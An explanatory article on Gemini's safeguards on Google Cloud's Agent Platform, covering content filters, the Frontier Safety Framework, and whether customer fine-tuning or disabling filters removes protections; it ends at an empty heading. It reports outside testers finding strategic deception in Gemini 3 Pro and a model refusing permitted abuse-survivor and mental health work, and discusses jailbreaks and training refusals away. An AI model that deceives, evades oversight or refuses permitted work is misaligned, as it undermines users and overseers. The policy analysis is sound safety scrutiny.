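# Fine-tuning, adjustable safety filters and reserved capacity for Gemini on Google Cloud: which safeguards survive customer changes

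## The platform, the safety framework and the protections around a Gemini model

Gemini is Google's family of large AI models. Businesses can rent access to Gemini from Google Cloud, the part of Google that sells computing services, and build it into their own software through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (the Agent Platform). Customers can train some models further on their own examples, adjust or switch off some of the filters that screen answers for harmful content, and reserve serving capacity for their own traffic. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes a Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework), which sets out how Google plans to keep its most capable models from contributing to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The Framework relies on safeguards in and around the model, some of which customers can change.

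### The Agent Platform and its neighbours

Google sold the service as Vertex AI until 22 April 2026, when it renamed it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and changed the name in its Google Cloud contract terms. Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, presented the platform as the evolution of Vertex AI and announced that all Vertex AI services would now be available only through it. Some of Google's sample code for the platform still sets an option labelled "vertexai". The new name is easy to confuse with Gemini Enterprise, the workplace product into which Google also merged its earlier Agentspace, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026).

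Developers use the Agent Platform to choose a model, build an application on it and run that application. The catalogue has more than 200 models, from Google and from other companies such as Anthropic. Much of the platform is for building agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps. Among the customers whom Gerstenhaber and Bachman quote, Comcast rebuilt the assistant that helps its internet subscribers with faults, PayPal builds payment agents, and Color Health runs an assistant that checks whether women are eligible for breast cancer screening. Google picked these testimonials, but they show the usual arrangement well enough: a company stands between Google and the people who type the questions, and it makes some of the safety decisions that Google makes in its own products.

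For the Gemini app, Google's public chat product, Google builds both the application and the model, so no other company sits between Google and the user. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes stricter protections for users under 18 and monitoring for misuse of the company's consumer products.

Programmers can also use Gemini through the Gemini Developer API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another), which requires little more than a Google account and a key. According to Google Cloud's comparison of this API with the Agent Platform, the Developer API has standard terms, the same price for everyone and no dedicated capacity. It has a free tier in some places, and Google may use free-tier prompts and answers to improve its products. The Agent Platform requires a Google Cloud account with billing. It offers enterprise terms on data and security, a commitment that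 Google will never use the customer's prompts or answers to improve Google products, and support for regulated work such as health care. It also offers full support for model tuning and access to Provisioned Throughput, which is model-serving capacity reserved for one customer. A developer who moves from one service to the other has to retrain any customised model.

Customers of the Agent Platform get Google's newest models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the general release of Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon over nine days in November 2026. On 20 November, two days after the last of these releases, Google made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older model that is still current.

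### The path of a request

A bank might run a help assistant on its website using Gemini. When a visitor types a question, the bank's software puts it in a request with system instructions, which tell the model its task, its tone and the topics to avoid. The software can also attach safety settings. It sends the request to the Agent Platform under the bank's credentials, so Google can tell which account it came from. Three safeguards apply before the visitor gets an answer: filters that the bank cannot change, the model's own training, and filters that the bank can change. Google also monitors the account as a whole for abuse.

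A content filter is a classifier outside the model that scores content for harm and can block it. Google sets the fixed filters, and the customer cannot turn them off. These filters can reject the prompt itself, in which case the bank's software receives a reason code instead of an answer. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the prohibited content in these cases is usually child sexual abuse material.

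If the question passes, it reaches the model, which Google has trained to refuse or avoid harmful requests. Google reports using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. This safety training is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, and no safety setting in the bank's request changes it. The bank can steer the model with system instructions, and the visitor can try to talk the model out of its safety training altogether, which is called a jailbreak. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* acknowledges that a motivated attacker may succeed. It recommends using the model's default behaviour and the fixed filters without further protection only for work "where no malicious input is expected", a condition that a public help assistant is unlikely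 to meet.

The model's answer then passes the adjustable content filters, if the bank has them on. These score the answer, and only the answer, in four categories:

- hate speech, meaning harmful comments that target identity or protected attributes;
- harassment, meaning threats, bullying or abuse of another individual;
- sexually explicit content;
- dangerous content, which "promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities".

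For each category, the bank can set a blocking threshold, the harm score at which the filter blocks content, or leave the filter off, which has been the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filters are separate from the model, so a jailbreak that works on the model does not disable them. Google Cloud considers this their main strength. A drawback of the separation is that blocking an answer does not change the model's behaviour. The filter empties the answer and returns a reason code, but sends no signal back to the model.

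The fixed filters also check the model's answer, but Google's two guides differ on what the filters look for there. One lists child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, and leaves the copying of existing text to a separate citation filter. The other lists child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text. This difference may be one of labelling. For severe harm, it matters more that neither guide mentions weapons or cyber attacks among the fixed filters' targets. However, the guides for customers may not list every check. The word "usually" in the account of prohibited content leaves room for other material, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on safeguards that act while the model is answering.

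The last protection, abuse monitoring, covers an account's overall pattern of use more than any single answer. Google Cloud runs automated classifiers over customers' activity to find breaches of its policies. If they flag something suspicious, Google may log the prompts, and authorised employees may read them and ask the customer for an explanation. A customer can lose access after repeated or severe abuse. The customer's contract affects how much of this monitoring applies, and separate logging rules cover a contract category of Gemini models called Google Frontier Models. For a company like the bank, one visitor's misuse could count against everybody. Since November 2026 the bank can attach an anonymised identifier for each visitor to its requests, which according to Google Cloud helps confine the consequences to the person responsible.

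The bank can add its own protections. It can buy Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens both questions and answers and looks for jailbreaks, or have a second, cheaper Gemini model check whether each exchange is safe. These extras can be stronger than the standard filters, but they exist only where a customer chooses to pay for them, and a customer who intends to misuse the model won't.

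### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for detecting when a model has become capable enough to contribute to severe harm, and for reducing the risk once it has. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and lists version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the latest. The framework covers misuse in three domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes matters on a large scale. It also covers the risks that a model could speed up AI research and development faster than society can manage the dangers, and that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, could undermine human control over it.

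The framework's central concept is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a capability level at which a model could, without mitigations, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets a CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then determining the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the CBRN CCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, compared with having no generative AI, to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for risks that are significant but not severe. Google has set one TCL each for CBRN and misalignment, but none yet for cyber attacks or manipulation. The misalignment TCL applies when a model knows enough about its own situation, and is good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

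All of these levels describe what a model can do before it is restrained by what Google calls mitigations. Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations counter misuse or misaligned behaviour once a model is in service. Google's examples for misuse are safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, detecting and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and rewarding people who report flaws. Google does not name the adjustable content filters among these examples.

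The adjustable filters were probably never meant to cover the harms that the Framework addresses. The harms they sort into categories are mostly everyday ones. A harassing message hurts the person who receives it, but almost any person or language model can write one. Google deals with such harms through its content policies and general safety practices, and reserves the Framework for harms whose scale depends on what a highly capable model adds. A publisher of crime novels that turns off the harassment filter may get uglier text, but the change doesn't make it easier for anyone to produce a nerve agent.

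The fourth category, dangerous content, is less clearly separate from the Framework. Instructions for making a weapon would count as dangerous content, so the filter might stop an answer that the Framework also covers. But the filter scores how likely a text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, not how much the text would help a particular person carry out an attack. A dry answer to one technical question in a long series could help an attacker without looking alarming. Turning the filter off is therefore not the same as turning off protection against biological weapons, and the filter is no substitute for that protection when it is on.

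### Fine-tuning, and the question it raises

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what it produces for a given input. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example prompts paired with the desired answers, and the training moves the model towards answers of that sort. Google Cloud suggests at least about 100 examples; an insurer might use a few hundred claims letters, each labelled with the correct category. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power. Adapter tuning takes less because it trains only a relatively small set of added weights, called the adapter, and leaves the base model unchanged. When the insurer sends a request, the adapter and the base model together produce the answer.

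Google's safety training and a customer's fine-tuning are thus the same kind of operation. Both change behaviour by changing the model's weights, and the customer's training comes last. Experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuning on a few hundred claims letters weakens the safety training, and how much more a dataset of deliberately chosen examples would weaken it. Google recognises the danger in the context of theft and sabotage, where it argues for guarding the weights because their release or unauthorised modification "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". A customer who fine-tunes Gemini has Google's permission, uses Google's tools and never needs to take the weights away, so Google can keep its filters and monitoring around the altered model even if the safety training has weakened.

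The question is which of Google's safeguards against severe harm remain after a customer makes the changes that the Agent Platform allows. Changing the filter settings can remove a layer of screening but leaves the model as it was, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. Reserving capacity should affect neither the filters nor the model, but it is unclear whether Google monitors reserved traffic as it monitors other traffic. How much each change matters depends on how heavily Google relied on the affected safeguard when it judged the model safe to release.

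## What the Frontier Safety Framework requires of a deployed model

Under the Framework, if Google finds that a model is below every CCL and TCL, it accepts the model for release because of what the model cannot do. If the model reaches one of these levels, Google has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. A customer who weakens a safeguard therefore weakens the case for releasing a model that has reached one of these levels but, at least on paper, does not affect the case for a less capable model.

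### From capability test to release

Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it carries out a critical capability assessment to find out how close the model is to each level. Much of the evidence comes from early warning evaluations, tests of dangerous capabilities built around particular threats. In some, the model tries to break into a simulated computer network. In others, experts try to extract information from the model that would help with a stage of a chemical or biological attack. A low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, so Google aims to test it with the kind of software and computing power that people are likely to combine with it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve company policies and finds a commitment to draw out a model's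 full capabilities in seven, including the previous version of Google DeepMind's.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL because it tests models at intervals, and a model that is below a CCL at one assessment might pass it before the next. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response plan. Most plans add mitigations, but Google may also move the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant. The alert threshold is only a warning, unlike a TCL, which marks a capability that Google considers risky in itself.

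For a model that reaches a misuse level, Google develops safeguards against misuse of that capability and tries to defeat them. It then judges the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Framework has a list of factors that this judgement "could" take into account:

- how well the safeguards work, for example how often the model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks;
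- how likely misuse is, whether the model's capabilities might improve after the assessment, and how likely it is that someone will get round the safeguards or disable them;
- how widely Google will deploy the model;
- what other companies' public models can do, and how well protected they are;
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and how serious the results were.

The comparison with other companies can reduce the protection that Google considers sufficient. If a rival's public model is at the same level and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

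At a CCL, but not at a TCL, Google also prepares a safety case, an evidence-based argument that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the review of this safety case as a step before an external launch. Google releases the model only after the Framework's "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. After release, Google may revise its assessment and safeguards in response to monitoring or incidents, and it sends material changes to a safety case back to the governance function.

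Google can skip the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function decides that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, on 30 September (Riley, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, 2026). About two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety. An early release like this might qualify for the exception, but the dates don't show that Google skipped the assessment, since a company can finish one well before publishing it.

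Google promises to review the Framework at least once a year. Version 3.1, the April text, was still current in September 2026, when Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) referred to it as the latest. A model card is a short document on a model's uses, limits and test results.

### What Google found in its Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, passed the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. The model was tested on two sets of cyber attack exercises. In the older set, each of the 12 hard exercises tested a single difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Google counted an exercise as solved if at least one of 75 attempts succeeded. The newer set had 13 exercises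 that required a whole attack in several stages, and the model completed none of them.

In the CBRN tests, experts compared the model's help with what an attacker could find on the web, and found that it mostly saved time. Google placed the model below the CBRN alert threshold, which an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed, even though the newer model did better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark. Between the two assessments, Google had changed its method to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone. In a manipulation study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than a set of flashcards did on most measures, but not detectably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

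Google's reasoning about risk can depend heavily on what a model is unable to do. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation.

Google has not repeated the full assessment for every later model. For several models in the cheaper Flash line, it relied on results from another Gemini model after checking that the new one was not meaningfully more capable in the Framework's domains.

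| Model | Evidence Google relied on | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Its own full evaluations | Cyber alert threshold reached; no CCL |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own evaluations | Cyber alert threshold reached; no CCL |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro results and extra cyber tests | Below the cyber CCL; unlikely to reach any other |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro results and extra cyber tests | Below the cyber CCL; unlikely to reach any other |
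| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Its own evaluations | CBRN and cyber alert thresholds reached; no TCL or CCL |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash results | Unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL |

The finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from its model card, as quoted in ConductAtlas's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. According to the card, the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro. The two later entries that rest on this finding come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* also refer readers to the assessment of a Pro model.

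By August 2026 a Flash model had come closer to the CBRN CCL than Gemini 3 Pro. In tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

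Google also ruled out the CBRN TCL "with reasonable confidence", because it judged that the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete the attack paths Google considered most important. These two findings are hard to reconcile. The TCL covers less serious harm, so one would expect a model to reach it before coming close to the CCL. Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy in the model card.

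Although none of these Gemini 3 models reached a CCL, Google released them with safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse as a precaution. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google lists filters on users' queries, further filtering and processing of inputs, and fine-tuning to align the model's answers with its safety guidelines. These safeguards were meant to block answers that give concrete help with an attack while allowing general or textbook material. Google strengthened them for Gemini 3.6 Flash to make it harder to jailbreak, and updated them again for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The query filters are probably separate from the adjustable content filters, which score only the model's answers. Changing the content filter settings may therefore not affect the query filters, but Google does not say in the Gemini 3 Pro report whether the query filters also run on the Agent Platform.

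The Gemini 3 Pro report and the model cards for Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash describe no tests of customer-tuned models and no tests with the adjustable filters off. The lack of tests on tuned models is the bigger problem, because results for the original model may not hold after tuning. The filters are off by default and don't affect the model's capabilities.

The Gemini 3 results do not carry over to Gemini 4, for which Google published a much longer assessment. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers safeguards during training and inference, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted access scheme. Eight pages cover how well the safeguards against misuse work, compared with little more than a page in the Gemini 3 Pro report, which suggests that Google's case for Argon relies more on safeguards. They include how much harmful cyber and CBRN material the safeguards catch and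 how well they resist jailbreaks, but none of the headings mentions customer tuning. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research from Argon, although some parts of the work are becoming automated with humans still involved.

### Whether a fine-tuned model counts as a new version

The Frontier Safety Framework does not mention customers and has no rule about their fine-tuning. "Fine-tuning" occurs only in the phrase "safety fine-tuning", as an example of Google's own mitigations, and Google Cloud appears only in the address of a link about infrastructure security. The scope section sets limits by type of risk and does not distinguish between models that Google alters and models that others alter, so it is unclear whether the Framework covers a model that a customer has fine-tuned.

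The rule that comes closest to covering customer fine-tuning applies to a "subsequent version" of a model that Google has already assessed. Before deploying such a version externally, Google determines whether there has been a "substantial modification" and whether it needs to assess the model's capabilities again. Suppose an insurer has fine-tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash on its claims letters. The rule would apply only if the insurer's model counted as a version of a frontier model, the insurer's use of it counted as an external deployment, the training counted as a substantial modification, and Google were responsible for checking.

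The glossary makes it fairly easy to call the insurer's model a version. Google treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and the insurer has added only a small adapter to a base that Google trained. But the definition refers to versions that arise over a model's lifecycle, and the process built on it is about Google's own development and releases. The word "frontier" also raises some doubt, because Google reserves it for models whose general capabilities are close to or above those of its other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash may no longer qualify now that Gemini 4 is out. Google says it may check models outside the frontier too, but does not commit to doing so.

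An external deployment is a release to anyone outside Google. The insurer's model fits this definition because Google hosts it and gives the insurer access to it. But the wording equally allows the reading that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September and the insurer has since adapted a model it already had.

It is harder to show that fine-tuning is a substantial modification. The glossary doesn't define the term, but the main text sets two conditions for a new assessment. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe that this improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Training a model on claims letters makes it better at handling them, which has no bearing on severe harm. Training it on a large collection of attack code might add a dangerous skill, which could meet both conditions. But the conditions are not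 designed to catch the change most likely to weaken Google's safety training, which is training the model to stop refusing harmful requests. That would meet neither condition, provided that the model gained no new ability.

CCLs describe what a model could do without mitigations, so removing a mitigation should not move a model closer to one. Further training can also change how safely a model behaves without setting off a new capability assessment. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, did 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash on an automated test of safety in several languages. Google called the decline slight, and its reviewers found that the losses in its automated safety tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. Because the new model was not meaningfully more capable in the Framework's domains, Google relied on the earlier assessment. The language test covers ordinary content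 policies, so the result is not evidence of weaker protection against weapons.

Google undertakes to carry out every step in the Framework, including the checking. It looks for capability changes in "various checkpoints" (saved states of a model) after a round of later-stage training, and it decides which checkpoints to examine. It could run its lighter, automated tests on customers' models, but it has not committed to doing so. The phrase "subsequent version" most naturally refers to Google's own next release.

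Under that reading, Google can still consider customer tuning when it assesses the original model. Its residual-risk factors include the chance of mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" and improvements in capability after the assessment. Fine-tuning could cause both. Google also says that it tries to assess the systems people are likely to build with a model, and an insurer's tuned assistant is one of those. Its argument for guarding the weights against tampering applies here too, because training affects the safeguards in the same way whether or not it is authorised.

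These passages do not create a duty. Google "could" consider the listed factors, and it has to assess residual risk only for a model that has reached a CCL or TCL. Google thinks Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to have reached either, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to it. Google also made tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November, about two months after it published the model card. The Framework allows for revisions in response to monitoring and incidents, but it does not name opening a model to customer training as a reason for revision.

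The size of a deployment may count in favour of a tuned model, which typically serves one company. According to the Framework, small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones. The exception for low-risk deployments refers to releases restricted to particular organisations, which sounds similar. This reasoning works well for an insurer whose staff use the model to sort letters, but less well if the insurer puts the model on a public website. It works worst if the customer is the attacker, because someone who wants a model that helps with a weapon needs only one private copy. Google's example of a low-risk release involves trusted testers, and nothing in the Framework indicates that every paying customer counts as one.

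The Framework treats the loss of some safety training as tolerable in a model below every level, on the grounds that such a model can't do enough harm. That reasoning is only as reliable as Google's measurements of the model's capabilities. If a model refused some of the testers' questions, its scores would understate what it could do once a customer had trained the refusals away. Google does not say in the Gemini 3 Pro report whether its testers used a version without safety training, but it describes the outside testers' results as a baseline for judging further mitigations, so those testers may have used a less protected model. This matters more for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is past the alert threshold for both CBRN and cyber. One of Google's reasons for placing it below the CBRN CCL was that experts had to steer it, and a customer with expert data might be able to train some of that steering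 into the model.

Safeguards make it acceptable to release a model at a CCL, so a customer who trains them away removes part of the justification for the release. At the misalignment TCL, Google can accept a model even without adequate mitigations if it is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways, and much fine-tuning is meant to change them, so a finding about the original model's propensities might not be true of the customer's version.

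### Who would decide

Someone at Google would have to decide whether letting customers tune a model calls for reassessing its risks. In the Framework's three-sentence section on governance, Google states that it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new TCLs and the stricter security standard. It criticises the governance section for not specifying who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. For the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported only that the decision had gone through its internal processes.

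The same post finds little accountability to anyone outside the company. Google says it will involve external experts "as needed", but not when or what information they would receive. Anthropic has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The post also describes the misalignment TCL as vague and says Google should explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm. A clearer distinction might help explain the puzzling pair of findings on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

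An outside review found a more basic uncertainty about what Google DeepMind was claiming to be safe. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent three months reviewing the company's safety case, a published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing it and setting out its reasoning openly, but they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model. They also could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its guardrails, tools and memory.

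That safety case dealt with Google's internal use of the model, so the criticism does not transfer directly to misuse by customers. But what the "model" includes would matter just as much for a Gemini model at a CCL that customers could tune. If Google's argument depended on the model's original safety training, it would no longer cover a version whose safety training a customer had weakened. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For a tunable model, one such condition could be a marked drop in refusals after fine-tuning, which Google could detect only by testing the tuned version.

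## Adjustable content filters

Customers can change the adjustable content filters more easily than any other protection, with a line or two in a request. The filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content.

### Scores, methods and thresholds

When the filter for a category is on, it gives each answer two scores from 0 to 1. The probability score reflects how likely the answer is to be harmful in that way, and the severity score reflects how bad the harm might be. The filter then sorts each score into one of four levels: negligible, low, medium or high.

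The probability and severity scores can differ widely. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini Developer API, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence may be more likely to count as harmful, though the second describes a worse injury. *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers using Google's app-building platform Firebase, gives friendly insults as an example of high probability and low severity, and a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence as an example of the reverse.

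Agent Platform customers can choose between two blocking methods. Under the PROBABILITY method, the filter compares only the probability score with the blocking threshold. Under the SEVERITY method, it also uses the severity score and blocks the answer if either score is high enough. At the same threshold, SEVERITY should therefore block everything that PROBABILITY blocks, and sometimes more.

The customer can set a different threshold for each category. From strictest to loosest, the options are:

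- BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, which blocks scores of low, medium or high;
- BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE, which blocks medium or high;
- BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, which blocks only high;
- BLOCK_NONE, which blocks nothing but still returns the scores to the customer's software;
- OFF, which blocks nothing and returns no scores.

Google Cloud documents a sample response in which the filter blocked an answer as dangerous content. The answer had a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium). The table shows what would happen to this answer at each threshold.

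| Threshold for dangerous content | PROBABILITY method | SEVERITY method | Scores returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Blocks | Blocks; either score is enough | Yes |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Blocks | Blocks; either score is enough | Yes |
| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Blocks | Blocks, because of the probability score | Yes |
| BLOCK_NONE | Lets it through | Lets it through | Yes |
| OFF | Lets it through | Lets it through | No |

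The choice of method makes no difference here because the probability score is already at the top level. It could matter for hate speech, where the same answer scored negligible for probability (0.11) and low for severity (0.28). With the hate speech threshold at BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, the SEVERITY method would block the answer and the PROBABILITY method would not. A small difference in score can also change the level, as a severity of 0.28 counts as low in this sample while 0.31 counts as medium in another. Google Cloud's guide doesn't give the cut-off points.

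SEVERITY is the more useful method for severe harm, because it could catch a calm technical answer that scores low for probability but high for severity. Google's documents give different defaults. The filter guide gives SEVERITY, but Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, a technical reference page last updated in October 2025, gives the probability score. The June 2026 version of the filter guide limits the PROBABILITY default to models older than Gemini 1.5, which may explain the difference, so the reference page is probably out of date. Customers can't choose a method in the Google Cloud console, the service's web interface, or in the Developer API, because both use only probability.

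### Off by default

The default seems to have been BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE before Google changed it to OFF with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The May 2025 version of Google's *Understand and use safety settings* describes the filters as blocking content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google Cloud's current filter guide still lists BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default in its instructions for one type of request, but lists OFF as the default elsewhere on the same page.

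The date of the change is less clear. *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025), by two Google Cloud product managers, already described the filters on Vertex AI as off by default in February 2025, before Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google may have changed the default earlier on Vertex AI than in its other services, or earlier for some models than for others.

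The adjustable filters are off by default, so whether developers turn them on matters more than whether they lower them. An application has these filters only if its developer knew about them and thought them worth using. An insurer that has never opened the safety settings has no adjustable filtering, just like a customer who deliberately switched everything off.

Google leaves the filters off by default because it considers the model's "inherent safety" enough for most uses. This argument is less convincing if a customer's fine-tuning has weakened the model's safety training, but Google sets the default by model version. Customers with tuned models may have more reason than most to turn the filters on, since the filters use a separate classifier that fine-tuning doesn't change.

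Google Cloud doesn't let every customer use BLOCK_NONE with generally available models, even though it blocks no more than OFF and gives customers more information. The guide doesn't give a reason. A customer without access can get a similar result with BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, which returns scores and blocks only answers at the top level. In the Firebase guide, Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to developers who have their own moderation system and doesn't mention any restriction.

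Google's guides also differ on what the filters screen. Google Cloud describes the Agent Platform's adjustable filters as available only for answers, but according to the Firebase guide, which covers both the Agent Platform and the Developer API, they also evaluate prompts. The Developer API does block prompts, and it has an extra adjustable category for jailbreak attempts. The Firebase guide also lists a civic integrity category, for content that might mislead voters, but only for some models and regions. Agent Platform customers would be unwise to rely on the adjustable filters to stop a dangerous prompt before it reaches the model.

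Google Cloud does not update the adjustable filters for a model version after releasing it, though it may change them for the next version. This makes a customer's results more predictable, but if people learn to phrase harmful answers so that they score low, the weakness lasts until the customer moves to a newer model. Detecting and patching jailbreaks, one of the Framework's deployment mitigations, requires a safeguard that Google can change while a model is in service.

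### Protections that stay on

If a customer turns off every adjustable filter, the model's safety training stays in place, as do the fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and for sensitive personal data, such as bank account or national identity numbers.

Some developers have found that the settings control less than they had expected. Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, was building a platform where victims of sexual violence could record their experiences and turn them into structured reports for legal use. Techzine reported that after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in 2025, Gemini blocked this material even when developers had allowed it in the settings. Darcy also found that the model now refused to give general mental health support. That the model itself refused suggests that its training is at least part of the cause.

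None of the four adjustable categories is specific to biological, chemical or cyber risk. The closest is dangerous content, which the Firebase guide defines as including instructions for weapons, along with illegal goods, self-harm and other dangerous activities. Cyber attacks would have to come under a general phrase such as "harmful acts". One threshold governs the whole category, so a drugs charity that loosens the filter to let its assistant discuss overdoses also loosens it for instructions on making a weapon.

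The filter categories match the Framework's other domains even less closely. Harmful manipulation can be a polite, persuasive answer that is not hateful, harassing, sexual or dangerous. The civic integrity category comes closer, but it covers only elections and isn't available everywhere. No category corresponds to AI research and development or to misalignment. It is hard to see how one could, since code that speeds up AI research looks much like any other code.

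Google's Firebase guide describes built-in protections in all Gemini models "against severe harms (such as child exploitation, cyberattacks, and dangerous weapons)". These apply to every prompt and response, and customers can't modify or disable them. But the guide's list of filters that customers can't adjust has only two entries, one for child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content and one for sensitive personal data. The protections against weapons and cyber attacks could be safety training, separate classifiers, or both.

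Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training but not a separate classifier. Google reported query filters for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that it uses classifiers, but Google Cloud's safety guides for the Agent Platform list none for these domains.

Google's cyber models are indirect evidence that the standard model has a protection customers can't switch off. Google Cloud has versions of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity that only approved customers can use, and their technical names include "cyber-permissive". These versions would have little purpose if customers could get the standard model to do the same work by turning off the dangerous content filter.

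Two of Google's competitors give developers a clearer account of their blocks in these domains. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* describes filters designed to stop extended, end-to-end CBRN work while allowing general scientific discussion. Anthropic advises developers to detect these blocks, retry with an older model and keep a log to help find false positives. OpenAI's help page on checks and blocks for biological and cybersecurity requests suggests leaving out procedural details that the task doesn't need, and explains what to send to support if OpenAI repeatedly blocks harmless work.

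A vaccine researcher on the Agent Platform would have more trouble finding out what had happened. If Google blocked the researcher's prompt, the reason code might be PROHIBITED_CONTENT, which Google Cloud says usually means child sexual abuse material, OTHER, which covers all remaining reasons, or a code meaning that the reason is unspecified. The researcher couldn't tell from any of these that a safeguard against biological weapons had stopped the request, and so would struggle to know whether to rephrase it, ask Google for help or look for a software fault.

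### Reasons to switch the filters off, and the case for a stricter default

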